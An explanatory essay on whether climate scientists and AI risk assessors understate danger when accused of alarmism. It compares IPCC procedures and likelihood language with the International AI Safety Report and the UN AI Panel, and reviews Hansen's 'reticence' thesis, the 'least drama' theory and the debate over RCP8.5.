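# Do scientists understate risk when they are accused of alarmism? Climate assessments and AI risk assessments compared

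## How scientific risk assessments are written, and three ways they can understate a danger

Critics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating the danger of global warming. Some historians and scientists reply that this pressure, together with the ordinary norms of science, has led climate scientists to understate it. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI). Have the experts who assess its risks for governments softened what they write while critics mocked such worries?

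People often confuse three questions. The first is whether a statement was too weak for the evidence behind it. The second is why it was weak, and fear of critics is only one possible reason. The third is whether the weak wording, whatever its cause, was a mistake or a sensible choice.

Alarmism means stating a danger more strongly than the evidence supports. In politics the word is often an accusation, which people make whether or not the evidence supports it. Opponents of climate policy accuse climate scientists of alarmism. Scientists also accuse campaigners and journalists who go beyond the published findings, and occasionally each other. "Doomer" is a newer and ruder word. In the AI debate it is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Those who want AI to advance quickly use it most, though some of the people it describes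 have adopted it half-jokingly. In climate debates "doomer" usually means someone who thinks it is already too late to act, and climate scientists are among those who use it as a criticism.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. It was founded in 1988 and has 195 member states. Every five to seven years, its volunteer authors review the published research in three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The sixth round ended in March 2023. For the seventh, the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the physical-science volume for August to October 2026.

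Governments first agree the outline of each report. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on first-hand observation of IPCC meetings, describes delegates contesting single terms, such as "fossil fuel", even at this stage. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the elected bureau of each working group chooses among them. In its rules of procedure, the IPCC (2013) asks for a range of scientific views, a mix of authors with and without IPCC experience, gender balance and, normally, at least two authors from developing countries.

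The authors send their first draft to experts, and any expert may register to comment. They send the second to both experts and governments, along with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that presents the findings to ministers and the press. The authors must answer every comment on both drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is out. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments for the Sixth Assessment Report, including 78,007 for the physical-science volume. According to an IPCC graphic, that volume had 234 authors, who worked through 14,000 publications.

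Governments then "accept" the chapters as a whole, without debating sentences, and the cover of the full report must carry a note that they have "not approved [it] in detail". But they "approve" the summary line by line, in a session that usually lasts a week, with the authors on the podium. The IPCC (2024) defends this procedure as a way to make the summary clearer, and says that authors are present to keep it consistent with the chapters.

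De Pryck describes a messier process. If a few delegations dislike a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many do, a formal contact group meets, sometimes for days. If they find no compromise, the disagreement may go into a footnote or the minutes, or the delegates may agree to delete the passage. Governments cannot easily change a statement against the authors' will without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors also have some leverage. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. But De Pryck also suggests that authors who foresee a government's "red line" may censor themselves before the session begins, which would be much harder to detect afterwards.

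John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's leadership, maintained in 2007 that no wording in the summaries had changed for political reasons. That is hard to say of the 2014 session on cutting emissions. Governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, and frustrated authors suggested afterwards that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. De Pryck finds, though, that most government comments make the text clearer.

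Comparing a summary with its chapters can help show where language was softened. A summary milder than its chapters suggests that the softening happened in the approval session, while chapters that are too mild suggest that the scientists, or the research they had to work with, understated the risk. The comparison is imperfect because authors may amend a chapter after approval to match the summary, though they have to list such changes in writing.

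### Words with percentages attached

IPCC authors also share a fixed vocabulary for probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tied each likelihood word to a range:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
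| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can add a few more where they need them, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The Sixth Assessment kept the scale.

The ranges overlap. "Likely" correctly describes both an outcome with a 70% chance and one with a 97% chance, so an author can pick a weak word without writing anything false. The guidance discourages this. It tells authors to choose the wording that gives the reader the most information, and to give the numbers themselves where they have them. It also encourages them to report the tails, meaning the outcomes at the far ends of the range of possible outcomes, because risk depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is.

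A second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, grades the evidence and how far experts agree about it, not probability. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's use of this language, raises the concern that because a "key finding" has to carry a grade, knowledge that is hard to grade tends not to become a key finding.

### The two AI assessments

No government approves the AI reports line by line. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, after which Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and full ones in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the original rules, gives the chair the final decision on scope, writers and content, including the wording.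 In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had mattered to him that the British government agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

That arrangement was still in place for the 2026 edition, when the writing team, by then more than 30 people, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gives only technical feedback. Under the 2024 rules, a panel member who still objects at the end can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix, but cannot block a sentence. Senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies also commented on the 2026 edition, and the writers used the comments they thought appropriate. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI,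 whose products are the subject of the report.

The original rules do not require anyone to publish drafts, comments or replies, as the IPCC does, so an outsider who suspects that a sentence has been weakened has to rely mainly on comparing one edition with the next. The rules also do not set a scale of likelihood words, so if one edition uses "could" and another uses "may", there are no agreed percentages to compare. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by adding forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

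The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) is even newer. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) give the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. UN employees may not join, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said there were more than 2,600 candidates. He recommended the 40, and the Assembly appointed them.

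Governments therefore had a say in who sits on the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but they have no say in what it writes. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, rests on "broad consensus", and members do not each vouch for every point. Even without diplomats involved, forty people from different countries and disciplines can still soften a strong statement among themselves. A first comprehensive report should follow in 2027.

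The two AI efforts have people in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, also sit on the UN panel. Both efforts are also limited in scope. The Assembly confined the UN panel to non-military uses of AI, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of the technology. If a danger is missing because it is out of scope, its absence is not evidence that the authors were afraid to include it.

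### Three kinds of understatement

In an invented example, a harbour town asks a committee of scientists how far the sea will rise there by 2100. A fair reading of the evidence gives a central estimate of 50 centimetres, with a 92% chance of more than 30 centimetres, enough to flood the quay, and a 5% chance of more than 150 centimetres, at which point the sea wall fails.

The committee might publish a central estimate of 35 centimetres that is too low, perhaps because its model leaves out some of the melting ice.

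The committee could also understate the danger without publishing a wrong number, by giving the correct 50 centimetres but leaving out the 5% chance that the wall fails. This omits a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but very harmful. If the damage is 10 million dollars when the wall holds and 1 billion when it fails, a town that hears only about the central case plans for a loss of 10 million. The expected loss, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 million, almost six times as much.

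Or the committee might get all the numbers right in its working papers, including a 92% chance that the quay will flood, and then write only that the quay "may" flood. On the IPCC's scale, 92% is "very likely". "Likely" would slightly understate the risk, and the town would learn almost nothing from "may".

These faults need different tests. One can test a low central estimate by waiting and measuring the sea level. Waiting is a poor test of a missing tail, because the wall will hold in 19 towns out of 20 and the committee that didn't mention the danger will seem to have been right. For that fault, one has to ask what researchers knew at the time and whether they reported it. For example, *Uncertainty* recounts that the IPCC's 2007 report left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its assessment and noted the omission. Weak wording is the easiest of the three to check, provided the assessment's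 own numbers are public.

### From a low forecast to bias, and from bias to pressure

Suppose the sea at the harbour then rises by 70 centimetres. The committee's central estimate of 50 was too low, but that doesn't show that anyone was at fault. If a central estimate is the midpoint of the possible outcomes, the actual rise should exceed it half the time.

Several forecasts that miss in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than a single miss. If ten independent forecasts are each equally likely to prove too high or too low, the probability that all ten prove too low is 1 in 1,024. Forecasts from a single field are seldom independent, though, because they share models and data, and one missing process can make all ten too low. Many are also projections, estimates of what will happen *if* stated conditions hold, such as a given path of emissions. If emissions take another path,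 the outcome can differ from the projection without any error in the science. Forecasts should also be judged against the evidence available when they were written, since a later discovery can show that a forecast was wrong without showing that it was biased.

If assessments do understate risk, the cause may have nothing to do with politics. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, which makes the range of outcomes too narrow. They suggested that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. They also warned that new estimates stick too closely to old ones. If a danger looks worse with each round of research, that habit alone would keep assessments behind the evidence. Finally, they pointed to the trade-off between false positives (announcing an effect that isn't there) and false negatives (missing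 one that is). Scientists who guard hard against false positives will produce more false negatives, even without political pressure. The thesis that scientists err "on the side of least drama" draws on a similar asymmetry.

Showing that political pressure led scientists to understate a risk takes separate evidence, such as a draft that changed after a complaint, testimony from people who were present, or milder writing by authors under attack than by equally well-informed colleagues who were not. Even open pressure may achieve little. At the IPCC's 2021 approval session, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence on the climate. The authors maintained that the statement was factual. According to *Uncertainty*, the delegates compromised by replacing "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land" in the description of what had warmed,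 and kept the claim of certainty. At the same session, the German delegation pushed for stronger language, asking why something the authors had marked "virtually certain" was not stated as fact.

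## The view that scientists understate danger

James Hansen, who became director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in 1981, has made the best-known case that climate scientists understate danger. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he traced the idea to a lawsuit carmakers had brought against California's air-pollution regulator. Hansen had said the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to name even one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't, although the relevant scientists had seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets in conversations and emails.

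Hansen used the term "scientific reticence" for this reluctance to state a serious danger plainly before the evidence is complete. Some of it comes from good habits, since science depends on scepticism. But journals also more readily accept papers "larded with caveats", and scientists worry more about raising a false alarm today than about having failed to warn of a disaster decades away.

Hansen had met the same reluctance after he told the US Senate in 1988 that greenhouse gases were already warming the planet. The journalist Richard Kerr then reported on a scientific conference where many participants objected to Hansen's testimony. One told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

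### Why Hansen thought delay was dangerous

The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century, excluding rapid changes in ice flow. Hansen thought the flow was likely to speed up because melting leads to further ice loss. Wet ice is darker than snow, so it absorbs more sunlight. Meltwater drains to the base of an ice sheet and lubricates it, and when floating ice shelves thin, the glaciers behind them slide faster into the sea.

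Hansen gave an example in which the ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount added doubles every decade. By 2055 they have added 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 centimetres, which a coastal city could perhaps live with. By 2095 they have added 511 centimetres, or about five metres. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time, but he was confident that it was a far better guess than a straight line.

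Waiting for proof is risky because ice sheets respond slowly at first. By the time the rise in sea level is unmistakable, it may be too late to prevent most of it. The oceans keep warming after greenhouse gases stop increasing, and as an ice sheet shrinks, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer. Countries also need decades to replace their power stations and vehicles.

Hansen wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish its own plain-language report on the ice sheets. He didn't want the IPCC to be bolder, since its caution was part of what made governments accept its conclusions.

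### The cost of an alarming paper

Hansen also suspected that caution helped scientists' careers. In a 1978 paper, the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed to gain authority by doing so, and that those who played down the danger did better at winning grants.

Hansen's own experience was similar. In 1981 he and six colleagues published a paper in *Science* that predicted warming would stand out from natural variation in the 1990s and concluded that burning all the world's coal would put coastal cities at risk. NASA had funded the work with a pilot grant of $230,000 a year. One critic of the paper suggested that some scientists stress the worst case to get funders' attention. In *Scientific Reticence*, a draft for discussion, Hansen (2017) recalled that he lost funding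 instead. The Department of Energy had promised to continue it when it took over the research programme, but broke that promise and cited published criticism of the paper.

This is one man's account, and the department's managers may simply have found the criticism convincing. It also doesn't show that anyone else kept quiet as a result. Hansen conceded in 2007 that he could not prove reticence existed, and an outsider can't tell colleagues who hide their agreement from colleagues who disagree.

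A later episode that Hansen offered as a possible example of reticence looks more like disagreement. In 2016 he and 18 co-authors argued that continued high emissions could raise sea level by several metres within 50 to 150 years. A leading science reporter decided not to cover the paper because five of the six experts he contacted advised against it. If those experts were privately as alarmed as Hansen, they could have told the reporter. Hansen acknowledged that they might have sound reasons and asked to hear them.

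### Hansen's later versions of the argument

Hansen's recent criticism focuses more on the IPCC's methods. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) dispute the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They estimate about 4.5°C and rule out the IPCC's figure of 3°C with more than 99% confidence. They attribute the difference to the IPCC relying too heavily on computer models and too little on evidence from past climates and modern observations. But Hansen's own estimate was close to 3°C in his 2017 draft. Researchers have since found that the last ice age was colder than previously thought, which implies a more sensitive climate. So the IPCC's estimate could be too low for reasons other than timidity.

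Some scientists still suspect their colleagues of reticence. Hansen, Kharecha and Morgan (2025), in *Warning! This "Colorful Chart" is Censored by IPCC*, complained that IPCC reports omit their chart of how fast greenhouse gases are adding to the pressure on the climate. The title calls the chart "censored", but the abstract says only that it is omitted "perhaps because it reveals inconvenient facts". According to the blog post *The Danger of "Reticence on Steroids"*, Hansen used the quoted phrase in a December 2025 broadcast to describe how scientists now talk about the climate. *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, June 2026) bases its forecast of a record year on the same high climate sensitivity.

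### Erring on the side of least drama

Hansen's evidence for reticence was mostly personal. In 2013, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed a more general theory in *Climate change prediction*. They began with reviews that had compared IPCC projections with what happened and found that more projections were too low than too high.

Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists understate danger, or err "on the side of least drama", because of the qualities they admire in each other. Scientists are supposed to be restrained, dispassionate and sceptical, and one who seems emotional loses standing with colleagues. A forecast of several metres of sea-level rise provokes an emotional reaction, which most scientists feel is out of place in their work, so they ask for more evidence before accepting it than they would for a forecast of a few centimetres. When a whole field does this, the conclusions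 it accepts are too mild on average.

Brysse and colleagues think Hansen's account is incomplete, and argue that scientists especially fear predicting a disaster that doesn't come. If scientists merely feared being wrong, they would be as afraid of guessing too low as of guessing too high, and their errors should fall on both sides.

This can distort a field even if everyone is honest. Suppose the sea will rise by 50 centimetres, and 160 teams estimate the rise independently. Their methods are unbiased, and each team has a 25% chance of getting 40 centimetres, a 50% chance of getting 50, and a 25% chance of getting 60. The teams that get 60 find the result alarming, so they redo the analysis from scratch and publish whatever they get the second time. The table shows the expected number of teams publishing each figure, depending on which results they recheck.

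| Published estimate | No rechecking | Recheck only the 60s | Recheck the 40s and the 60s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 40 teams | 50 teams | 20 teams |
| 50 cm | 80 teams | 100 teams | 120 teams |
| 60 cm | 40 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams |
| Average | 50 cm | 47.5 cm | 50 cm |

Every team has published an honest result, and the teams that first got 60 were more careful than the rest. Yet the average is now 2.5 centimetres too low, and the number of high estimates has fallen from 40 to 10, so someone who wants to know how bad things might get will be misled more than someone who only wants the central figure. An assessment panel that summarises these papers faithfully will repeat the error. If the teams recheck low results as readily as high ones, the average is right again, but there are still only half as many high estimates as there would have been without rechecking.

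### Absorbed norms or fear of attack

Scientists might set a higher bar for alarming claims because they have absorbed the norms of their profession and apply them without noticing. Or they might think the evidence is good enough but hold back because they expect opponents to call them alarmists. Brysse and colleagues accept that both happen and that both lead scientists to understate danger, but they put more weight on the norms. They point out that attacks on climate scientists were fiercest in the United States, while the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world. They add that scientists have often resisted outside pressure, and that some may even react against it.

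The IPCC's international makeup is a weaker argument than it looks, because American scientists have been prominent in its reports and a few nervous authors can soften a text that everyone has to agree on.

Brysse and colleagues draw a better argument from a nonpolitical dispute. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, though no industry stood to lose from it. Since the 19th century geologists had preferred gradual causes, and associated sudden catastrophes with miracles and the Bible. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably recommend the hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

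Yet the claim that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs was surprising rather than alarming, since it put nobody alive in danger. Scientists are right to ask for more evidence for surprising claims, because such claims are more often false. They are biased only if they ask for more than the improbability justifies, or if they ask for less when the surprising news is good. Brysse and colleagues' definition covers surprising, dramatic and alarming conclusions, but the dinosaur case supports only the part about surprising ones.

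The secret ballot that one of Kerr's informants imagined would help to distinguish the two causes. Scientists who fear attack should give higher estimates in the ballot than in their reports, while those who have absorbed the norms should give the same estimates in both, because they believe the milder figure.

The little testimony of this kind that exists suggests deliberate restraint. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team in 2009 that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than those in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC reports, thought that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He attributed this partly to industry's attacks on an IPCC author after the 1995 report. But both men were ozone specialists, and two interviews can't establish what thousands of climate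 scientists privately believed.

### The asymmetry of scientific challenge

Outside attacks could bias a field even without frightening any scientists. *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010) takes this idea from the historian Paul Hirt's work on American forests. The timber industry hired skilled experts to attack any research suggesting that loggers should cut fewer trees. No one attacked the optimistic research as hard, so its mistakes survived. The accepted estimates of sustainable logging ended up more than twice as high as later research found credible.

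Freudenburg and Muselli expected the same in climate science. Fossil-fuel companies and the think tanks they support attack alarming findings and publicise reassuring ones. Climate scientists, trying to be fair to both sides, then give too much credit to reassuring findings that nobody has examined properly. The field's estimates can drift too low in this way even if no individual scientist is prejudiced.

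If scientists understate danger, new research should keep showing that things are worse than the accepted view holds. Freudenburg and Muselli tested this with reports in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They chose these newspapers because an earlier study had found that the four made climate science look more disputed than it was. Freudenburg and Muselli reasoned that newspapers leaning towards doubt would give plenty of space to findings that warming was milder than expected. They collected every news report on new climate findings in January, February, July and August of 1998 to 2002 and of 2008, and sorted the reports by whether the news was worse than scientists had thought, about as expected, or better.

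Of the 137 articles, 117 reported that things were worse than expected, 15 that they were as expected, and 5 that they were better. The proportions hardly differed between the two periods.

That ratio, more than 20 to 1, is weaker evidence about climate science than it seems. "Worse than scientists thought" makes a better headline than "about as expected". Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge that surprising results get more attention, but argue that these newspapers leaned toward doubt. They also explain, however, that political stories quoted think tanks for balance while science reporters quoted other scientists, so a habit of adding doubt to political stories doesn't show that science reporters passed over bad news. Several of the 137 articles may also cover the same study. Even a perfect sample would show only that the accepted view was too mild, which could just as well result from scientists'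 own norms. Freudenburg and Muselli called for caution and for tests by other methods.

### The same complaint about AI

People who worry about AI make a similar complaint about each other, mainly about campaigners, policy experts and people who work at AI companies rather than those who write scientific assessments.

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that many people who fear human extinction talk to politicians about smaller dangers instead. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern anyone raised was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much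 bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

Soares thinks this is bad tactics as well as bad practice. He says that when listeners notice a speaker is embarrassed by an idea, they conclude that the idea is fringe. They also notice when the remedy doesn't fit the danger. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Listeners might wonder why supporters who believed that everyone might die were asking for annual reports.

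Soares pointed to the endorsements for his book as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. This is some evidence that important people will listen to frightening claims, though Soares admits his sample is filtered in some ways. It is not evidence of what AI researchers believe in private.

One commenter on Soares's post doubted that there was much timidity to overcome. The people the commenter knew who had worked on SB 1047 were happy to say that the lack of constraints on AI companies was ridiculous. The commenter thought politicians in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable.

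Another commenter explained why someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might not call for AI development to stop. Some ways of stopping could make things worse, just as Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone did not get the revolution they had hoped for. Someone who declines to say "stop" for this reason is not hiding anything. A further reply was that people with this view often fail to mention that they *would* stop if they could do it safely, so outsiders think they are content to carry on. One participant agreed that this was an easy mistake and admitted making it.

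Gabriel Alfour makes a harsher charge. He and Connor Leahy, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, argued in an earlier post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, that people who hide their real views about AI are lying. Some readers objected that lies of omission are not lies, according to a follow-up, *On lies and liars*. Alfour (2026) then accused think tanks, testing organisations and funders, in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, of finding one respectable reason after another not to tell politicians about extinction. He suggests they are motivated by status and by friendships in a community closely tied to the AI companies. These motives differ from the fear of being called a doomer, although he also describes people worrying about seeming too extreme.

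Alfour's main evidence is that the campaign group ControlAI, whose lobbying plan he devised, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction risk, and that 112 supported its campaign. A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, and noted that 33 had signed an unrelated motion about AI. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. As with Soares's endorsements, the argument is about how politicians react. Alfour did raise an official publication in the discussion that followed. He wrote that if staff at Britain's AI Security Institute mainly care about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends does not mention it.

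People who avoid talking about the danger they care most about may also exaggerate another one. ControlAI used to campaign against deepfakes, and another critic accused it of greatly exaggerating their harm in order to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

Soares and Alfour write as though most of their colleagues privately agree that the danger is extreme. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found less agreement. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but more of the experts disputed such standard views than the interviewer had expected. Some people who sound mild in public may therefore be giving their real opinion. To find out how many, someone would have to collect estimates by secret ballot and compare them with what the same people say under their own names, as Kerr's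 informant imagined for climate science. Surveys of AI experts usually collect only the estimates.

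## The views that assessments are sound, or that they exaggerate

Many climate scientists think their field has described the danger about as well as the evidence allowed. In November 2019 the *New York Times* published an op-ed by the journalist Eugene Linden, "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", which argued that scientists had long underestimated how fast the climate would change. Linden cited a *Scientific American* essay, co-written by Oreskes, that attributed the underestimation partly to a perceived need for consensus. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback asked climate scientists to annotate the op-ed and published their comments as *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Most of the scientists rejected Linden's central claim.

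Linden wrote that in 1990 the IPCC had expected climate change to arrive at "a stately pace". Alexis Berg of Harvard pointed out that the panel had predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade under business as usual, faster than any warming in the past 10,000 years. The planet has since warmed slightly more slowly than that, partly because emissions were a little lower than the scenario assumed. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, added that in 1979 Hansen and others had guessed at about 3°C of warming by 2035, which now looks much too high. She thought Linden had picked out the forecasts that proved too low and ignored the rest.

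The reviewers found the op-ed's claims about ice harder to dispute. Berg conceded that polar ice is melting faster than scientists first predicted, and said they had made very cautious predictions because they knew very little about ice sheets then. But he denied that the IPCC had called Antarctica stable in 1990. It had named the West Antarctic ice sheet a "special concern", with enough ice resting below sea level to raise the oceans by about 5 metres, and judged a major outflow "not likely" within the next century. Lauren Simkins of the University of Virginia, who found the science in the op-ed largely accurate, said people had believed Antarctica was stable because they lacked observations that might have shown otherwise.

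This defends the scientists' motives better than it defends their estimates. When researchers have barely observed an ice sheet, "we can't tell" is more accurate than "not likely", although Berg noted that the IPCC had also heavily stressed the uncertainties. Simkins said that scientists are still discovering important processes and adding them to their models, which could explain low early estimates even if no one feared sounding alarmist.

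Victor Venema of the University of Bonn wrote "No evidence provided" beside Linden's claim that bureaucratic caution and politics had slowed the science, and nearly the same beside the claim that underestimating climate change had been enormously expensive. Linden's example was Hurricane Harvey, which did $125 billion of damage in and around Houston. Venema objected that this blamed the whole cost on scientists and none of it on politicians or the media. Kerr had studied with the climatologist Stephen Schneider in the late 1990s and remembered him as no less worried then than a decade later. In her view, governments ignored the scientists' warnings.

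The reviewers were defending their own profession, and a handful of volunteers can't speak for a whole field. But anyone can check what the IPCC wrote in 1990, and the reviewers are right about average warming.

### Should scientists study the worst cases more?

A field can predict average warming well and still neglect the worst outcomes. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued that climate science neglects them. They wanted researchers to study whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They blamed the neglect partly on the culture of "least drama" that Brysse and her colleagues had described, and partly on the Paris Agreement, which had drawn research towards its targets of 1.5 and 2°C. Complicated risks are also harder to study.

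Kemp and colleagues' main argument is about tail risks. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C, but they put the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C at 18%. Damage may also grow faster than temperature. They cite research on the four largest maize-producing regions, where the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They add that knowing the worst case can prompt people to prevent it, as when research on nuclear winter spurred disarmament efforts in the 1980s.

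Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophic outcomes deserve study, but denied that scientists were neglecting them. Burgess and colleagues counted how often the IPCC's two most recent volumes on impacts mentioned each of the emissions scenarios that researchers use to project warming. About half the mentions were of the most extreme scenario, RCP8.5, or its successor, SSP5-8.5. They also thought a somewhat lower scenario that Kemp's team had used, SSP3-7.0, was implausible, because it assumes a world in 2100 that relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy.

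Burgess and his colleagues suggested SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario. It leads to 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and they cited economic projections of damage equal to roughly 2 to 15% of world output. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries. They accepted that severe local harm was likely and that researchers should still explore unlikely global catastrophes.

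They also thought that exaggerating the danger is itself harmful. In the 1960s and 1970s, forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation encouraged several countries to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion, and encouraged China to adopt its one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, abruptly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. In an international survey of young people, 40% said they were hesitant to have children because of climate change.

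*Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), by Kemp and co-authors, argued that using a high-emissions scenario is different from studying catastrophe. A researcher can use RCP8.5 to estimate crop yields in one region without asking whether a failed harvest could start a war. The reply also cited studies, one of them co-written by Kemp, that searched IPCC reports and the wider literature and found high levels of warming under-represented relative to their likelihood. Both sides could be right, because they were counting different things. Scientists may have relied too much on one extreme emissions path while paying too little attention to how disasters spread.

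The reply includes a calculation of how small risks add up. Catastrophe could come from any of five sources: emissions, the climate's response, the direct impacts, fragile societies or badly chosen human reactions. If each has a 99% chance of turning out without catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Kemp and colleagues point out that the five aren't independent, and imply that this makes matters worse. It does make the consequences worse, but if each still has a 1% chance of going wrong and the failures tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than 5%. The 1% is also an assumption, so the calculation doesn't establish the actual risk of catastrophe.

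### A worst case mistaken for a forecast

RCP8.5 is named after the extra heating it assumes by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that the scenario's designers meant it as a worst case. It lay at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without new climate policy. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Partly because of poor communication between the energy modellers who design these scenarios and the climate scientists who use them, many people came to present RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing was done.

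A study can correctly project what would happen if emissions tripled and still alarm readers too much if they think emissions probably will triple. In 2017, Hadi Dowlatabadi and Justin Ritchie, who was later one of Burgess's co-authors, questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this scenario. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters urged scientists to stop treating the scenario as the most likely outcome.

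In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next round of climate models dropped it. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible", given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and the recent path of emissions. They call plausibility a subjective judgment and decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model:

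| Scenario | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Central estimate of warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old, successor to RCP8.5) | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High (new, countries roll back climate policies) | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new, policies stay as they were in 2025) | 2,814 | 2.9°C |

Some of the drop reflects real progress. Hausfather, Peters and Forster took the average of the published scenarios without new climate policy, about 3.5°C by 2100, as a fairer guess at where the world had been heading. On that basis, policy and technology account for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the preliminary version of the new medium scenario. The remaining 1°C or so was never likely, so anyone who called RCP8.5 business as usual overstated the expected warming by that amount. The mistake lasted for years in a field that supposedly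 errs on the side of least drama.

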